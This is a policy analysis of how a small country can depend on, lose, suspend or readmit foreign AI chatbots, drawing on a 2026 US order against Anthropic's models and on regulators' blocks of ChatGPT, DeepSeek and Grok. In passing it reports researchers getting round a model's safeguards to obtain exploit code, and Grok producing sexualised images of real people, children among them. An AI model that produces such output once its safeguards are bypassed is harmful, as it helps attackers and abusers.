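A ban across the whole market would probably need to rely on the security exception in WTO rules. The exception lets a government take action "which it considers necessary" for its essential security interests in certain circumstances, including an emergency in international relations. In 2019 a panel hearing Ukraine's complaint about Russian transit restrictions ruled that panels can review whether such an emergency exists. In 2022 other panels rejected the United States' argument that the exception covered its tariffs on steel and aluminium. The United States appealed to a body that has not had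 enough judges to hear cases since 2019, so the rulings have had no force.

Country B could therefore probably ban a Chinese chatbot without losing an important legal case. Retaliation is more likely. China's commerce ministry publicly objected to American sanctions on Chinese AI companies in October 2026 (Beijing Review, *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies*, 2026), and China can do far more damage to a small trading partner than to the United States. A neutral rule, such as one excluding any provider whose government can secretly order it to hand over data, would be easier to defend, but an official who applied it honestly might also have to exclude the American chatbot the hospitals already use.

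## When the home country restricts the system

A foreign-run chatbot can keep working in Country B only if its provider has both Country B's approval and continuing permission from its own government, Country A, to serve foreigners. Country A can withdraw that permission without consulting Country B or disputing its office's findings on safety, ownership or data. For AI, this risk was mostly theoretical until June 2026.

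### Nineteen days in June

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June. It directs agencies to develop a classified test of models' hacking abilities and to design a voluntary framework with developers. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models". A developer can then give the government up to 30 days' access before any other outsider, and work with it to choose the "trusted partners" who get access next. Under section 3(c), nothing in section 3 authorises a mandatory licence for releasing a model.

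On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to a small group of organisations that use it for cyber defence. Both run on the same underlying model, but Fable has much stronger safeguards against helping with attacks. Three days later, at 5:21 p.m. on a Friday in Washington (late evening in Lisbon), the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) describes an order to suspend all access by foreign nationals anywhere, including the company's own foreign employees. According to HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026), the department gave Anthropic 90 minutes. The company could not check users' nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone.

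The letter did not explain the security concern. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces it to a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way round Fable's safeguards and got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic replied that weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit code. An Australian commentary, *‘It is a Riddle, Wrapped in a Mystery, inside an Enigma’* (Nayyar, 2026), mentions press reports of a further reason, that Anthropic had given a South Korean telecoms company with Chinese links access to Mythos without the administration's approval.

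Washington did not consult its allies first, according to Nayyar. President Macron, hosting the G7 summit that month, called the controls "strictly nationalist". European leaders met Anthropic's chief executive there, but *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the London defence think tank RUSI, reports that they did not discuss the directive. The damage abroad was probably modest, because Fable had been on sale for three days and Anthropic's older models kept working. An order against a model that hospitals had used for a year would have done much more damage.

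Some American organisations regained access first. On 26 June the department exempted "certain trusted partners" from the licence requirement for Mythos, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The government lifted the controls on Fable on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access on 1 July, 19 days after the letter. Customers who bought Fable through Amazon, Google or Microsoft had to wait until Anthropic could re-enable it there. Anthropic was still negotiating access to Mythos for its foreign partners.

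Fable came back slightly changed, with a newly trained filter that blocks the reported technique in over 99 per cent of cases. The filter also stops more coding requests that are harmless, and passes them to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to powerful new models, staff to help test them and a share of its computing power. Foreign customers had to accept the outcome of talks in which their own governments had no part.

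OpenAI cooperated with the government before launch. On 26 June it released GPT-5.6 to around 20 companies whose participation the government had approved, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). OpenAI said only that it had "shared" the partners' participation with the government, which had asked it to limit the launch. Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026) dates the broad release to 9 July, so everyone else, including hospitals in allied countries, waited 13 days longer than the chosen firms.

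### Whether using a model abroad is an export

Commerce used an "is-informed" letter, a private notice to one company that it needs a licence for certain exports. The requirement takes effect at once, without the public consultation that a general rule would need. Mayer Brown identifies two legal grounds. One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. The other is a regulation on exports that might reach military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia.

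Either ground covers a nurse's chatbot only if sending a prompt and receiving an answer counts as exporting something. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, distinguishes three things the government might control. Weights fit export law best because they are the technology itself, but they stay on Anthropic's servers when a customer uses the model. Some answers, such as working attack code, might count as technology because they help someone build or use a controlled item. Control over all access to the running model is the hardest to justify, and Anthropic understood the letter to impose it.

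Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* also casts doubt on the theory. Export law treats the release of technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's country, but under a 2016 rule, potential access to technology is not a release. A user of Fable never sees the weights, the architecture or the source code. Commerce could reply that a rival can extract a model's abilities by distillation. But the rule on releases to foreigners inside the country excludes compiled programs, even though a patient expert can partly reconstruct their source code. If that possibility does not make sharing a program a release, the possibility of distillation probably does not make a chatbot's answer one either.

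Commerce's past practice also counts against the letter. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department said export controls did not cover remote access to software, and in January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to bring it under those controls. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities give some factual basis to the worry about foreign military intelligence, but calls a licence requirement for every foreigner unprecedented. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June. Commerce lifted the controls a week later, which probably left the court little to decide.

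These doubts offer a host country little reassurance. Anthropic thought the order was wrong but obeyed it the same day, as most companies would. Even a successful lawsuit would probably take longer than the interruption did.

### Licensing in practice

The government's best argument is that if a model on sale to the public can help attackers, officials cannot spend months writing a rule while people use it. According to Rozenshtein, David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said that a trusted partner had demonstrated a serious way round Fable's safeguards and that Anthropic refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. In July Jeffrey Kessler, who runs export controls at Commerce, told a House committee that the government had based the letter on its own assessment. "It wasn't based on a phone call," he said, according to S&P Global (2026). He added that such letters, unlike licence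 applications, do not need review by other departments.

Outsiders cannot check this, because the government has not published its evidence. Kessler named CAISI as the body that assesses models. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. Anthropic has an interest in reporting this, but if its account is accurate, it weakens the case for an emergency order.

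Critics on both sides of American politics describe the result as licensing. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argues that the executive order effectively set up an involuntary approval regime. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the administration's steps together created such a regime, though no single step did. It accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, and calls on Congress to give presidents a temporary power to restrict models, with mandatory disclosure and access to the courts. Days before the letter arrived, Anthropic's chief executive had published an essay calling for a power to block dangerous releases.

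Read literally, the order's disclaimer covers only its section on frontier models, so it did not stop Commerce from using export law. But Kessler told the committee that companies now know the department has "tools at our disposal" if they do not follow the order's voluntary route. The critics are right about the effect, since a developer that wants to sell its next model has a strong reason to ask first. This is worse for a host country than an ordinary licence, which would come with published criteria, a deadline and an appeal.

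The administration finalised the voluntary framework in August but kept it secret, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. It was still unpublished in mid-October, when Conner (2026) asked in *The Many Open Questions* whether it prevents developers from sharing models with other governments. This matters because the White House requested in September that new models be kept from Britain's testers, though it later dropped the request. The order also does not define a covered frontier model, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Country B therefore cannot tell which of its hospitals' next AI upgrades Washington might delay.

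### China controls the weights

China's Announcement No. 48 of October 2026 takes nearly the opposite approach. On 16 October the commerce and science ministries published a draft that would add 40 technologies to the list of exports that China prohibits or restricts. *China implements 'necessary' restrictions on AI, chips and solar power exports* (Chan, 2026) counts 23 AI technologies among them, from advanced large models to agents. The state newspaper Global Times reports in *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) that 14 of the 40 would be prohibited and 26 restricted. The prohibited items include core technology for models trained on sensitive national data and for agents that serve defence or core government work, which a foreign hospital is unlikely to want.

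A company can still export a restricted technology if it complies with the controls. The draft's thresholds for model weights include 2 trillion parameters, which Moonshot's Kimi K3 already exceeds with 2.8 trillion, and 10^26 training operations, which is also the threshold for South Korea's safety duty. The draft also includes a ranking test, which is harder to plan for because a rival's release can change a model's rank. ChinaTechNews' *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) reports that open releases would get their licences automatically. Automatic licensing would keep the weights available for now but also give Beijing a procedure it could tighten later.

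China has required advance registration for some technology transfers since 16 October, according to EconoTimes' *China Drafts Controls on 23 AI Technologies, Separates Service Access* (2026). On 22 October a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster announced that DeepSeek and another Chinese developer, MiniMax, had registered to release models openly and license them for use abroad. This registration is separate from the filing that a chatbot needs before it launches inside China.

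According to the same account, the proposed controls would cover putting a controlled model on servers abroad, but not access to it through a programming interface, website or app. So a nurse in Country B could keep using DeepSeek's website, while a hospital that wanted to license the next DeepSeek model for its own machines might need a Chinese official's approval. In June the American government cut off remote access, which China's draft would still allow.

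According to Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs*, the revision is routine and not directed at any country. But the exemption for online services may not last. Nayyar cites reports from early July that Beijing had talked to Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about restricting foreign access to their most advanced models. Comments on the draft closed on 15 November, and Beijing does not appear to have published a final list by early December, so the thresholds could still change.

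### What a host can arrange beforehand

The simplest protection is a notice clause, which makes Country B's permission conditional on the provider reporting any home-country order at once. But the provider can only pass on the warning it gets, which was 90 minutes in June. A contractual right to fall back on the provider's previous model would help more, since the June order did not cover older models. Providers can also promise to resist such orders. According to RUSI, Microsoft has told European customers that it would go to court if a government ordered it to suspend its services.

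A second supplier protects better but costs more. The law firm Baker McKenzie suggests building in several models where feasible, though it calls this "potentially costly and inefficient". The second supplier should ideally answer to another government. Two American suppliers would have been enough in June, when the letter named one company, but not under a rule covering every model with similar abilities. The hospital also needs to know where it uses the model. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises customers to trace indirect connections, such as office software that calls the model in the background or switches automatically to the newest version.

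Running the model's weights on the hospital's own machines is the only option that a foreign order cannot shut off. The hospital pays for servers and engineers and takes over the security work. Most of the best open models are Chinese, so the doubts about trained-in behaviour also apply.

Governments can negotiate assurances. Country B might ask Washington for a minimum notice period, or to put its hospitals on a list of trusted partners in advance. The June exemptions show that Commerce can write such a list within two weeks. Washington would probably want a concession on trade or regulation in return, and the assurance would depend on the reliability of the government that gave it. Allies are not guaranteed favourable treatment either. In January 2025 the Biden administration restricted exports of advanced chips even to NATO members such as Portugal. Nayyar notes that the next administration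 rescinded the rule that May.

A domestic model is the most expensive choice, and it often still depends on foreign technology. Nayyar cites an estimate that the United States had 74 per cent of the world's AI supercomputer capacity by mid-2025, against 4.8 per cent for the EU. RUSI points out that Singapore's national programme builds on Alibaba's Qwen. For a country of 20 million, it makes sense to adapt an open model to the local language as a backup, but not to train a frontier model to replace the foreign one.

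### A hospital network loses its chatbot for 19 days

Suppose a network of ten hospitals in Country B depends on a chatbot, and the model behind it becomes unavailable for the same 19 days as in the June case. All workload and cost figures are assumed. The chatbot answers 3,000 patients' questions a day, each of which would take a nurse 4 minutes. It also drafts 1,000 discharge letters a day, each saving a doctor 6 minutes. Without it, the network needs 200 more hours of nurses' time and 100 more hours of doctors' time every day. Over the 19 days, that is 5,700 hours, or €285,000 at €50 an hour.

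The network has three ways to respond. In the second column, it switches to an older model within a day without testing it. In the third, it has already put a substitute through the 3,000-question local test. Keeping that substitute ready costs €70,000 a year: two such tests at €25,000 each (500 hours of grading) and €20,000 for a standing connection.

| | No substitute | Untested substitute | Tested substitute |
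|---|---|---|---|
| Days without the service | 19 | 1 | 1 |
| Extra staff time | 5,700 hours | 300 hours | 300 hours |
| Cost of that time | €285,000 | €15,000 | €15,000 |
| Yearly cost of being ready | None | None | €70,000 |
| Rate of dangerous answers that testing has ruled out | Not applicable | None | Above about 0.1% |

The tested substitute saves €270,000 in an interruption like this one, so it pays for itself if one comes about every four years. That saving understates the problem, because covering 300 hours a day takes 40 extra full shifts, starting on a Saturday morning. The network could not find that many people, and many patients would get no answer.

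The untested substitute looks attractive in the table, but it would answer about 54,000 questions before the original returned, and nobody would know in advance how many of those answers would be dangerous. A rate of one in a hundred would mean 540. The substitute might be acceptable for questions about visiting hours if a nurse handled everything clinical.

Testing only after the cut-off is barely worth doing. Four doctors grading full time from Monday 15 June would finish on 6 July, five days after access returned. Eight doctors would finish on 24 June, but one week of service hardly justifies taking eight doctors off the wards during a staff shortage.

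The same order must not be able to stop the tested substitute, and the network should run the substitute for a day every few months to check that the switch works. It should also rerun its stored questions before going back to the original system, which returned in June with a new filter.

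## Suspending, blocking and readmitting a system

Country B may itself need to stop a chatbot, for example because an update has made its advice dangerous or the provider has broken a condition of its permission. If the provider has an office in the country, officials can treat it like any local firm. Otherwise they have to work through the companies that connect the provider to its users, each of which can stop only part of the service.

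### Who can stop a foreign service

| Measure | Who carries it out | How people get round it |
|---|---|---|
| Fine | The provider, or a court where it has assets | A provider with nothing in the host country leaves it unpaid |
| Order to the provider | The provider, which turns away visitors with local network addresses | Users connect through another country |
| Removal from app stores | Apple and Google | Installed copies keep working, and so does the website |
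| Network block | Internet and mobile operators | Users change a phone setting or connect through another country |
| Order to local customers | Hospitals, companies and public bodies | Staff use the service on their own phones |
| Payment block | Banks and card companies | Users take the free version or buy through a reseller |

Fines are the weakest of these measures against a company with no office in the country. France's data protection authority fined Clearview AI, an American facial recognition company, €20 million in 2022, and added €5.2 million the next year because Clearview had not obeyed the accompanying order. Clearview has no European office and maintains that EU law does not apply to it.

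Most network blocks use the domain name system (DNS), the internet's address directory. When a patient opens a chatbot's website, the phone asks the network operator's DNS server for the site's numerical address, and under a block the server doesn't supply it. The patient can get around this in about a minute by choosing a different DNS server in the phone's settings. The operator could instead discard all traffic to the provider's numerical addresses, but services on large clouds often share addresses with unrelated sites, which would go down too. A virtual private network (VPN) gets around both methods, because the operator sees only an encrypted connection to a server abroad. It also defeats the provider's own check on visitors' locations. China blocks many VPNs as well as foreign services, but most other governments would be reluctant to do the same.

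Payment blocks have a precedent in gambling. Norway forbids its banks to process payments to foreign betting companies that have no Norwegian licence. A host could block subscription payments for a chatbot in the same way, but most people use the free versions.

Ordering local customers to stop using a system is the most dependable way to suspend it, because a customer such as a hospital can disconnect a chatbot the same day and could lose its licence if it refuses. Bans on using a system on government devices work this way. The AI Act's power to withdraw a model from the market is formally much stronger, but the Commission would have to rely on the same app stores, operators and customers to enforce it against a provider with no European presence.

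### ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Grok

| Case | Legal basis | Time out of service | Conditions | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italy, ChatGPT, 2023 | Order under the GDPR to stop processing Italians' data | About 28 days | Better privacy notice, a way to object to training, an age question | Returned on 28 April 2023 |
| Italy, DeepSeek, 2025 | Order under the same GDPR power | No end date; the app left the stores but the website still worked | None set out for a return | DeepSeek denied that the GDPR applied |
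| South Korea, DeepSeek, 2025 | Regulator's advice under the Personal Information Protection Act | 72 days, new downloads only | Legal basis for sending data abroad, deletion of prompts already sent, Korean privacy policy | Returned on 28 April 2025 with some changes still unverified |
| Berlin, DeepSeek, 2025 | GDPR transfer rules, through a notice under the Digital Services Act | None imposed by the notice | Lawful transfers to China, or removal from German app stores | Left to Apple and Google |
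| Malaysia, Grok, 2026 | Communications and Multimedia Act 1998 | 12 days | Safeguards against illegal images | Returned on 23 January |
| Indonesia, Grok, 2026 | Ministry rules of 2020 on private online services | 22 days | Written commitments and continuing checks | Conditional return from 1 February |

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, opened its ChatGPT inquiry after press reports of a bug on 20 March 2023, according to its *Provvedimento 2 novembre 2024 n. 755* (2024). On 30 March it ordered OpenAI to temporarily stop processing Italians' data. The order was addressed to OpenAI, not to network operators. The European Audiovisual Observatory reports that OpenAI itself then cut off users in Italy and offered to cooperate.

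The Garante published its terms within two weeks and gave OpenAI until 30 April to meet them (Garante press release, *ChatGPT*, 2023). OpenAI had to tell people how it used their data, let them object to its use in training, and ask users their age. ChatGPT returned with a fuller privacy notice, an objection form, and a button for Italians to confirm that they were over 18, or over 13 with a parent's consent, though a younger child could also press it. The suspension did not settle whether OpenAI had been entitled to train on personal data. In November 2024 the Garante decided that the company had lacked an adequate legal basis for doing so and fined it €15 million, which OpenAI said it would contest.

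In January 2025, by contrast, DeepSeek replied to the Garante within a day that it had not entered the Italian market, had no plans to, and was not subject to the GDPR, according to the Garante's *Provvedimento del 30 gennaio 2025* (2025). It had removed its app from the Italian stores, but the Garante found that the website still worked for people who had already registered and concluded that DeepSeek was offering a service in Italy. The Garante also found several breaches, including storing data in China without the required safeguards and having no EU representative. It ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' data immediately and threatened criminal penalties, but did not tell operators to block the site.

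Two weeks later, the same company was cooperating in South Korea. Asia Business Daily's *DeepSeek App New Downloads Suspended* (2025) reports that DeepSeek appointed a local agent on 10 February and admitted that it had paid too little attention to Korean law. On the advice of the Personal Information Protection Commission (PIPC), it stopped new downloads on 15 February. Existing users could keep using the app, and the website stayed available, but the PIPC asked people not to enter personal information. A PIPC official later stressed that the company had suspended downloads voluntarily.

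The PIPC's inspection found that DeepSeek had been sending users' prompts to Volcano, a cloud service owned by ByteDance. According to Asia Business Daily's *DeepSeek Sanctioned by PIPC for Unauthorized Overseas Transfer of Data*, while downloads were suspended the company stopped new transfers of prompts, let users refuse to have their prompts used for training, and introduced an age check. When downloads resumed, it had a Korean privacy policy naming four foreign recipients of data, three in China and one in the United States. The PIPC had told it to delete the prompts Volcano already held, but an official said the commission had not yet been able to verify the deletion, according to Asia Business Daily's *DeepSeek Resumes App Downloads in Korea After Two Months*.

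The Berlin Data Protection Commissioner (2025) asked DeepSeek on 6 May 2025 to make its data transfers to China lawful, stop them, or withdraw its apps from German app stores. DeepSeek did not comply, and on 27 June the commissioner reported the apps to Apple and Google as illegal content under Article 16 of the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. A platform must examine such a notice but doesn't have to accept it. It risks liability mainly if a careful company could see the illegality without a detailed legal examination, which disputes over Chinese surveillance law and data transfers usually require. Cross-Border Data Forum's *From Transfers to Takedowns* objects that this method leaves Apple and Google to decide complex privacy disputes, and that non-binding notices could make an app "illegal" in one country but not another. The objection is fair, though the commissioner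 had few other ways to act against a company that ignored her.

Indonesia blocked Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, on 10 January 2026 over sexualised images of real people, including children. Malaysia followed a day later. The week before, Grok had limited its image tools to paying users, which critics thought inadequate, according to Fortune's *Grok blocked in Malaysia and Indonesia as sexual deepfake scandal builds* (2026). Malaysia's communications regulator, the MCMC, had sent two notices. The Star's *No Grok for now, says MCMC* (2026) reports the regulator's complaint that the replies relied mainly on users reporting bad images and "failed to address the inherent risks" of the tool's design. The MCMC then told internet providers to block Grok's website and app, according to Newswav's *Govt implements temporary ban on AI Grok to protect vulnerable groups* (2026).

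A network operator can block Grok's own site fairly easily. But Grok is also built into the social network X, whose traffic is encrypted, so the operator generally cannot identify requests to Grok there and block them without blocking X as well.

On 14 January X announced that Grok would no longer edit photographs of real people to put them in revealing clothes, including for paying users. Britain and California were also investigating by then, so the change cannot be attributed to the Malaysian and Indonesian blocks alone. Malaysia lifted its block after a meeting at which X confirmed that the safeguards were in place (Bernama's *MCMC Lifts Temporary Access Restriction On Grok* (2026)). Indonesia waited nine days longer and asked for the commitments in writing. Alexander Sabar, the official in charge, called the return conditional and open to review at any time, according to VOI's *X Corp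 Agree to Comply with Indonesian Law*. The Jakarta Post's *Indonesia lets Grok resume, lifting ban over sexualised images* (2026) adds that officials would keep verifying X's measures.

The EU did not suspend Grok. The European Commission announced a formal investigation on 26 January 2026, three days after Malaysia readmitted the service (*Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026). An investigation like this can lead to a better-reasoned decision, but it gives the provider less reason to act quickly than a block does.

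### What the Italian ban did to users

Almost all measurements of a suspension's effects come from Italy's four weeks without ChatGPT. Economists used the ban as a natural experiment, comparing Italians with people in similar countries before and after it. This method, called difference-in-differences, treats any change in Italy that the other countries did not share as an effect of the ban.

Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, followed about 8,200 software developers in Italy, Austria and France on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. Among those who listed an employer or other organisation, the daily chance of publishing a finished version of some software fell from roughly 24 in 1,000 to 12 in 1,000 in the first two working days, then recovered. Their other measures of output did not change significantly, and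 developers who listed no organisation showed no effect.

Kreitmeir and Raschky also looked for signs of evasion. On the first working day of the ban, Google's index of searches about VPNs was 52 percentage points higher in Italy than their model predicted without a ban, and it averaged 21 points higher over the week. Use of Tor bridges, hard-to-detect entry points to an anonymity network, rose by about 9 per cent. Searching for a VPN does not prove that someone used one, so the share of Italian users who kept using ChatGPT is unknown.

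In 2024 Kreitmeir and Raschky replaced that paper with a larger one, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*. It compared over 36,000 users in Italy, Austria, France and Spain over the four working days before the ban and the four after it. It found no significant overall effect on output, where the earlier paper had found a halving. The one exception was a fall of about a third in the chance that a developer closed an "issue" (a reported bug or task). Less experienced developers did better after the ban. They were about 10 per cent more likely to produce something in the first two working days, and project owners accepted more of their code. One possible explanation is that the ChatGPT of 2023 gave novices faulty code whose errors they could not spot.

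The study is limited because it covers only public projects and treats anyone who opened an account in 2017 or later as less experienced. Four days is also very short, and programmers could still use other AI tools, including GitHub's own assistant.

In *Beyond Code*, Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025) studied 88,022 GitHub users in Italy, France and Portugal from eight weeks before the four-week ban to four weeks after it. Losing ChatGPT cut their measure of productivity by 6.4 per cent and the use of new programming languages by 8.4 per cent. When it came back, reviews, discussions and other knowledge sharing rose by 9.6 per cent. Novices gained the most in productivity from having ChatGPT, the opposite of what Kreitmeir and Raschky's results suggest. The longer window in *Beyond Code* seems the better guide to a month's interruption, because software takes weeks to design, write and test,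 but it also leaves more time for something else to change in one country and not the others.

The ban also affected finance. Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues found in *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI* that analysts in Italy issued fewer forecasts than foreign analysts covering the same Italian companies. The gap between buying and selling prices for Italian shares widened, a sign of a less efficient market. The ban hurt the share prices of small and new companies more than those of others. The later journal article, *The impact of generative AI on information processing* (2025), adds that forecasts became less accurate.

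Nobody appears to have published a comparable study of the DeepSeek or Grok blocks. The Italian results are also a poor guide to how large the effect of a block would be now. People depend on chatbots far more than they did in 2023, which would make a block more disruptive, but they also have many more substitutes. The Italian studies measure only the ban's harms, not how much privacy it protected, so they don't show whether it was worth it.

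### When a suspension leads to conditions

A block can give a regulator bargaining power even if some people get around it with VPNs, because the provider loses customers and attention when most users lose access. OpenAI, DeepSeek in South Korea and X all made changes within weeks. The regulators had asked for steps a company could take quickly, such as adding a form, translating a policy or tightening a filter.

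DeepSeek's different conduct in Italy and South Korea is the most useful comparison, because the company and most of the complaints were the same. The Garante ordered a halt two days after its first questions and did not say what would end it. The PIPC let existing users continue, negotiated for ten weeks and specified what it wanted. These different approaches may explain DeepSeek's conduct. But the Korean market may also have been worth more to DeepSeek, which had appointed an agent there before downloads stopped, and two cases are too few to tell which explanation is right. For a small host, the Korean method looks the better one to try first, since it disrupts local users little and gives the provider a way to be readmitted.

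A block that people can get around is more useful to regulators for bargaining than for protecting the public. In Italy's DeepSeek case, the most exposed users were those who had already registered, and they could still log in through the website when the Garante made its order. With Grok, someone who wants to make a sexual image of a classmate has more reason than most to install a VPN. The victim does not need to use Grok, and a person in another country can make an image of a Malaysian woman despite Malaysia's block. If the change to Grok's image tool worked, it therefore protected Malaysians more than the block did.

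The regulators had limited means of checking that such changes worked, because the evidence was on the companies' servers abroad. Malaysia relied on X's confirmation, and South Korea allowed DeepSeek back before it could verify that prompts had been deleted. But a regulator can test some promises from outside by asking the image tool for forbidden pictures of consenting volunteers or adult staff.

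### Weights that people have already downloaded

None of these measures can recall an open-weight model. A downloaded copy runs without contacting the developer, so the developer cannot shut it off and network operators have no traffic to block.

A host could order websites in its territory to delete the file. A site can recognise an exact copy by its hash, a short code calculated from the file's contents, but compressing the model or training it slightly further changes the hash. People can also share copies through file-sharing networks or on disks. *Censorship Chokepoints* (2025) describes free tools such as Ollama that let people run models on their own machines, including versions with their safeguards removed.

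The Garante's order covers DeepSeek's service but not the weights of its R1 model, which the company had published ten days earlier. The full model is several hundred gigabytes and needs expensive machines, but some smaller versions run on a laptop. Italians who switched to one of these would have solved the Garante's main problem, because their prompts would no longer go to China. Private copies would worsen the problem if an open model produced sexual images of children. Blocking the original website would move its users to copies that no company monitors, so the host country would have to pursue the people who make or share the images.

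### Suspending the hospitals' chatbot

Suppose Country B's ten public hospitals use a foreign chatbot, and after an update it starts giving parents the wrong dose of a children's painkiller. The provider has no office in the country but also offers a free app there. On the first day the AI office orders the hospitals to send all clinical questions to nurses, which needs no cooperation from abroad. The chatbot can keep answering questions about visiting hours.

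The office sends the app's provider the dangerous answers and gives it five days to correct the fault or stop the app from answering questions about children's medicines in Country B. Meanwhile, the office warns the public. If the provider does nothing, the office asks Apple and Google to stop new downloads. It blocks the app on the network only as a last resort, because a block would also cut off people who use the app to practise English, and parents who got around the block would still be told the wrong dose.

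Before readmitting the chatbot to clinical work, the office repeats the questions the chatbot got wrong and adds 300 new ones about medicines. The provider must not see the new questions beforehand, or it could fix only those answers. As in the first local test, if all 300 new answers are safe, that would rule out a failure rate above about 1 per cent. The office could then let one hospital use the chatbot for two weeks while nurses check each clinical answer, and extend its use to the other nine hospitals if the nurses find no dangerous answers.

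The order should state these terms from the start, which the Garante's order against DeepSeek did not do. It should also lapse after, say, 60 days unless the office renews it with written reasons. Otherwise the office could keep a corrected system out by not reviewing it again.
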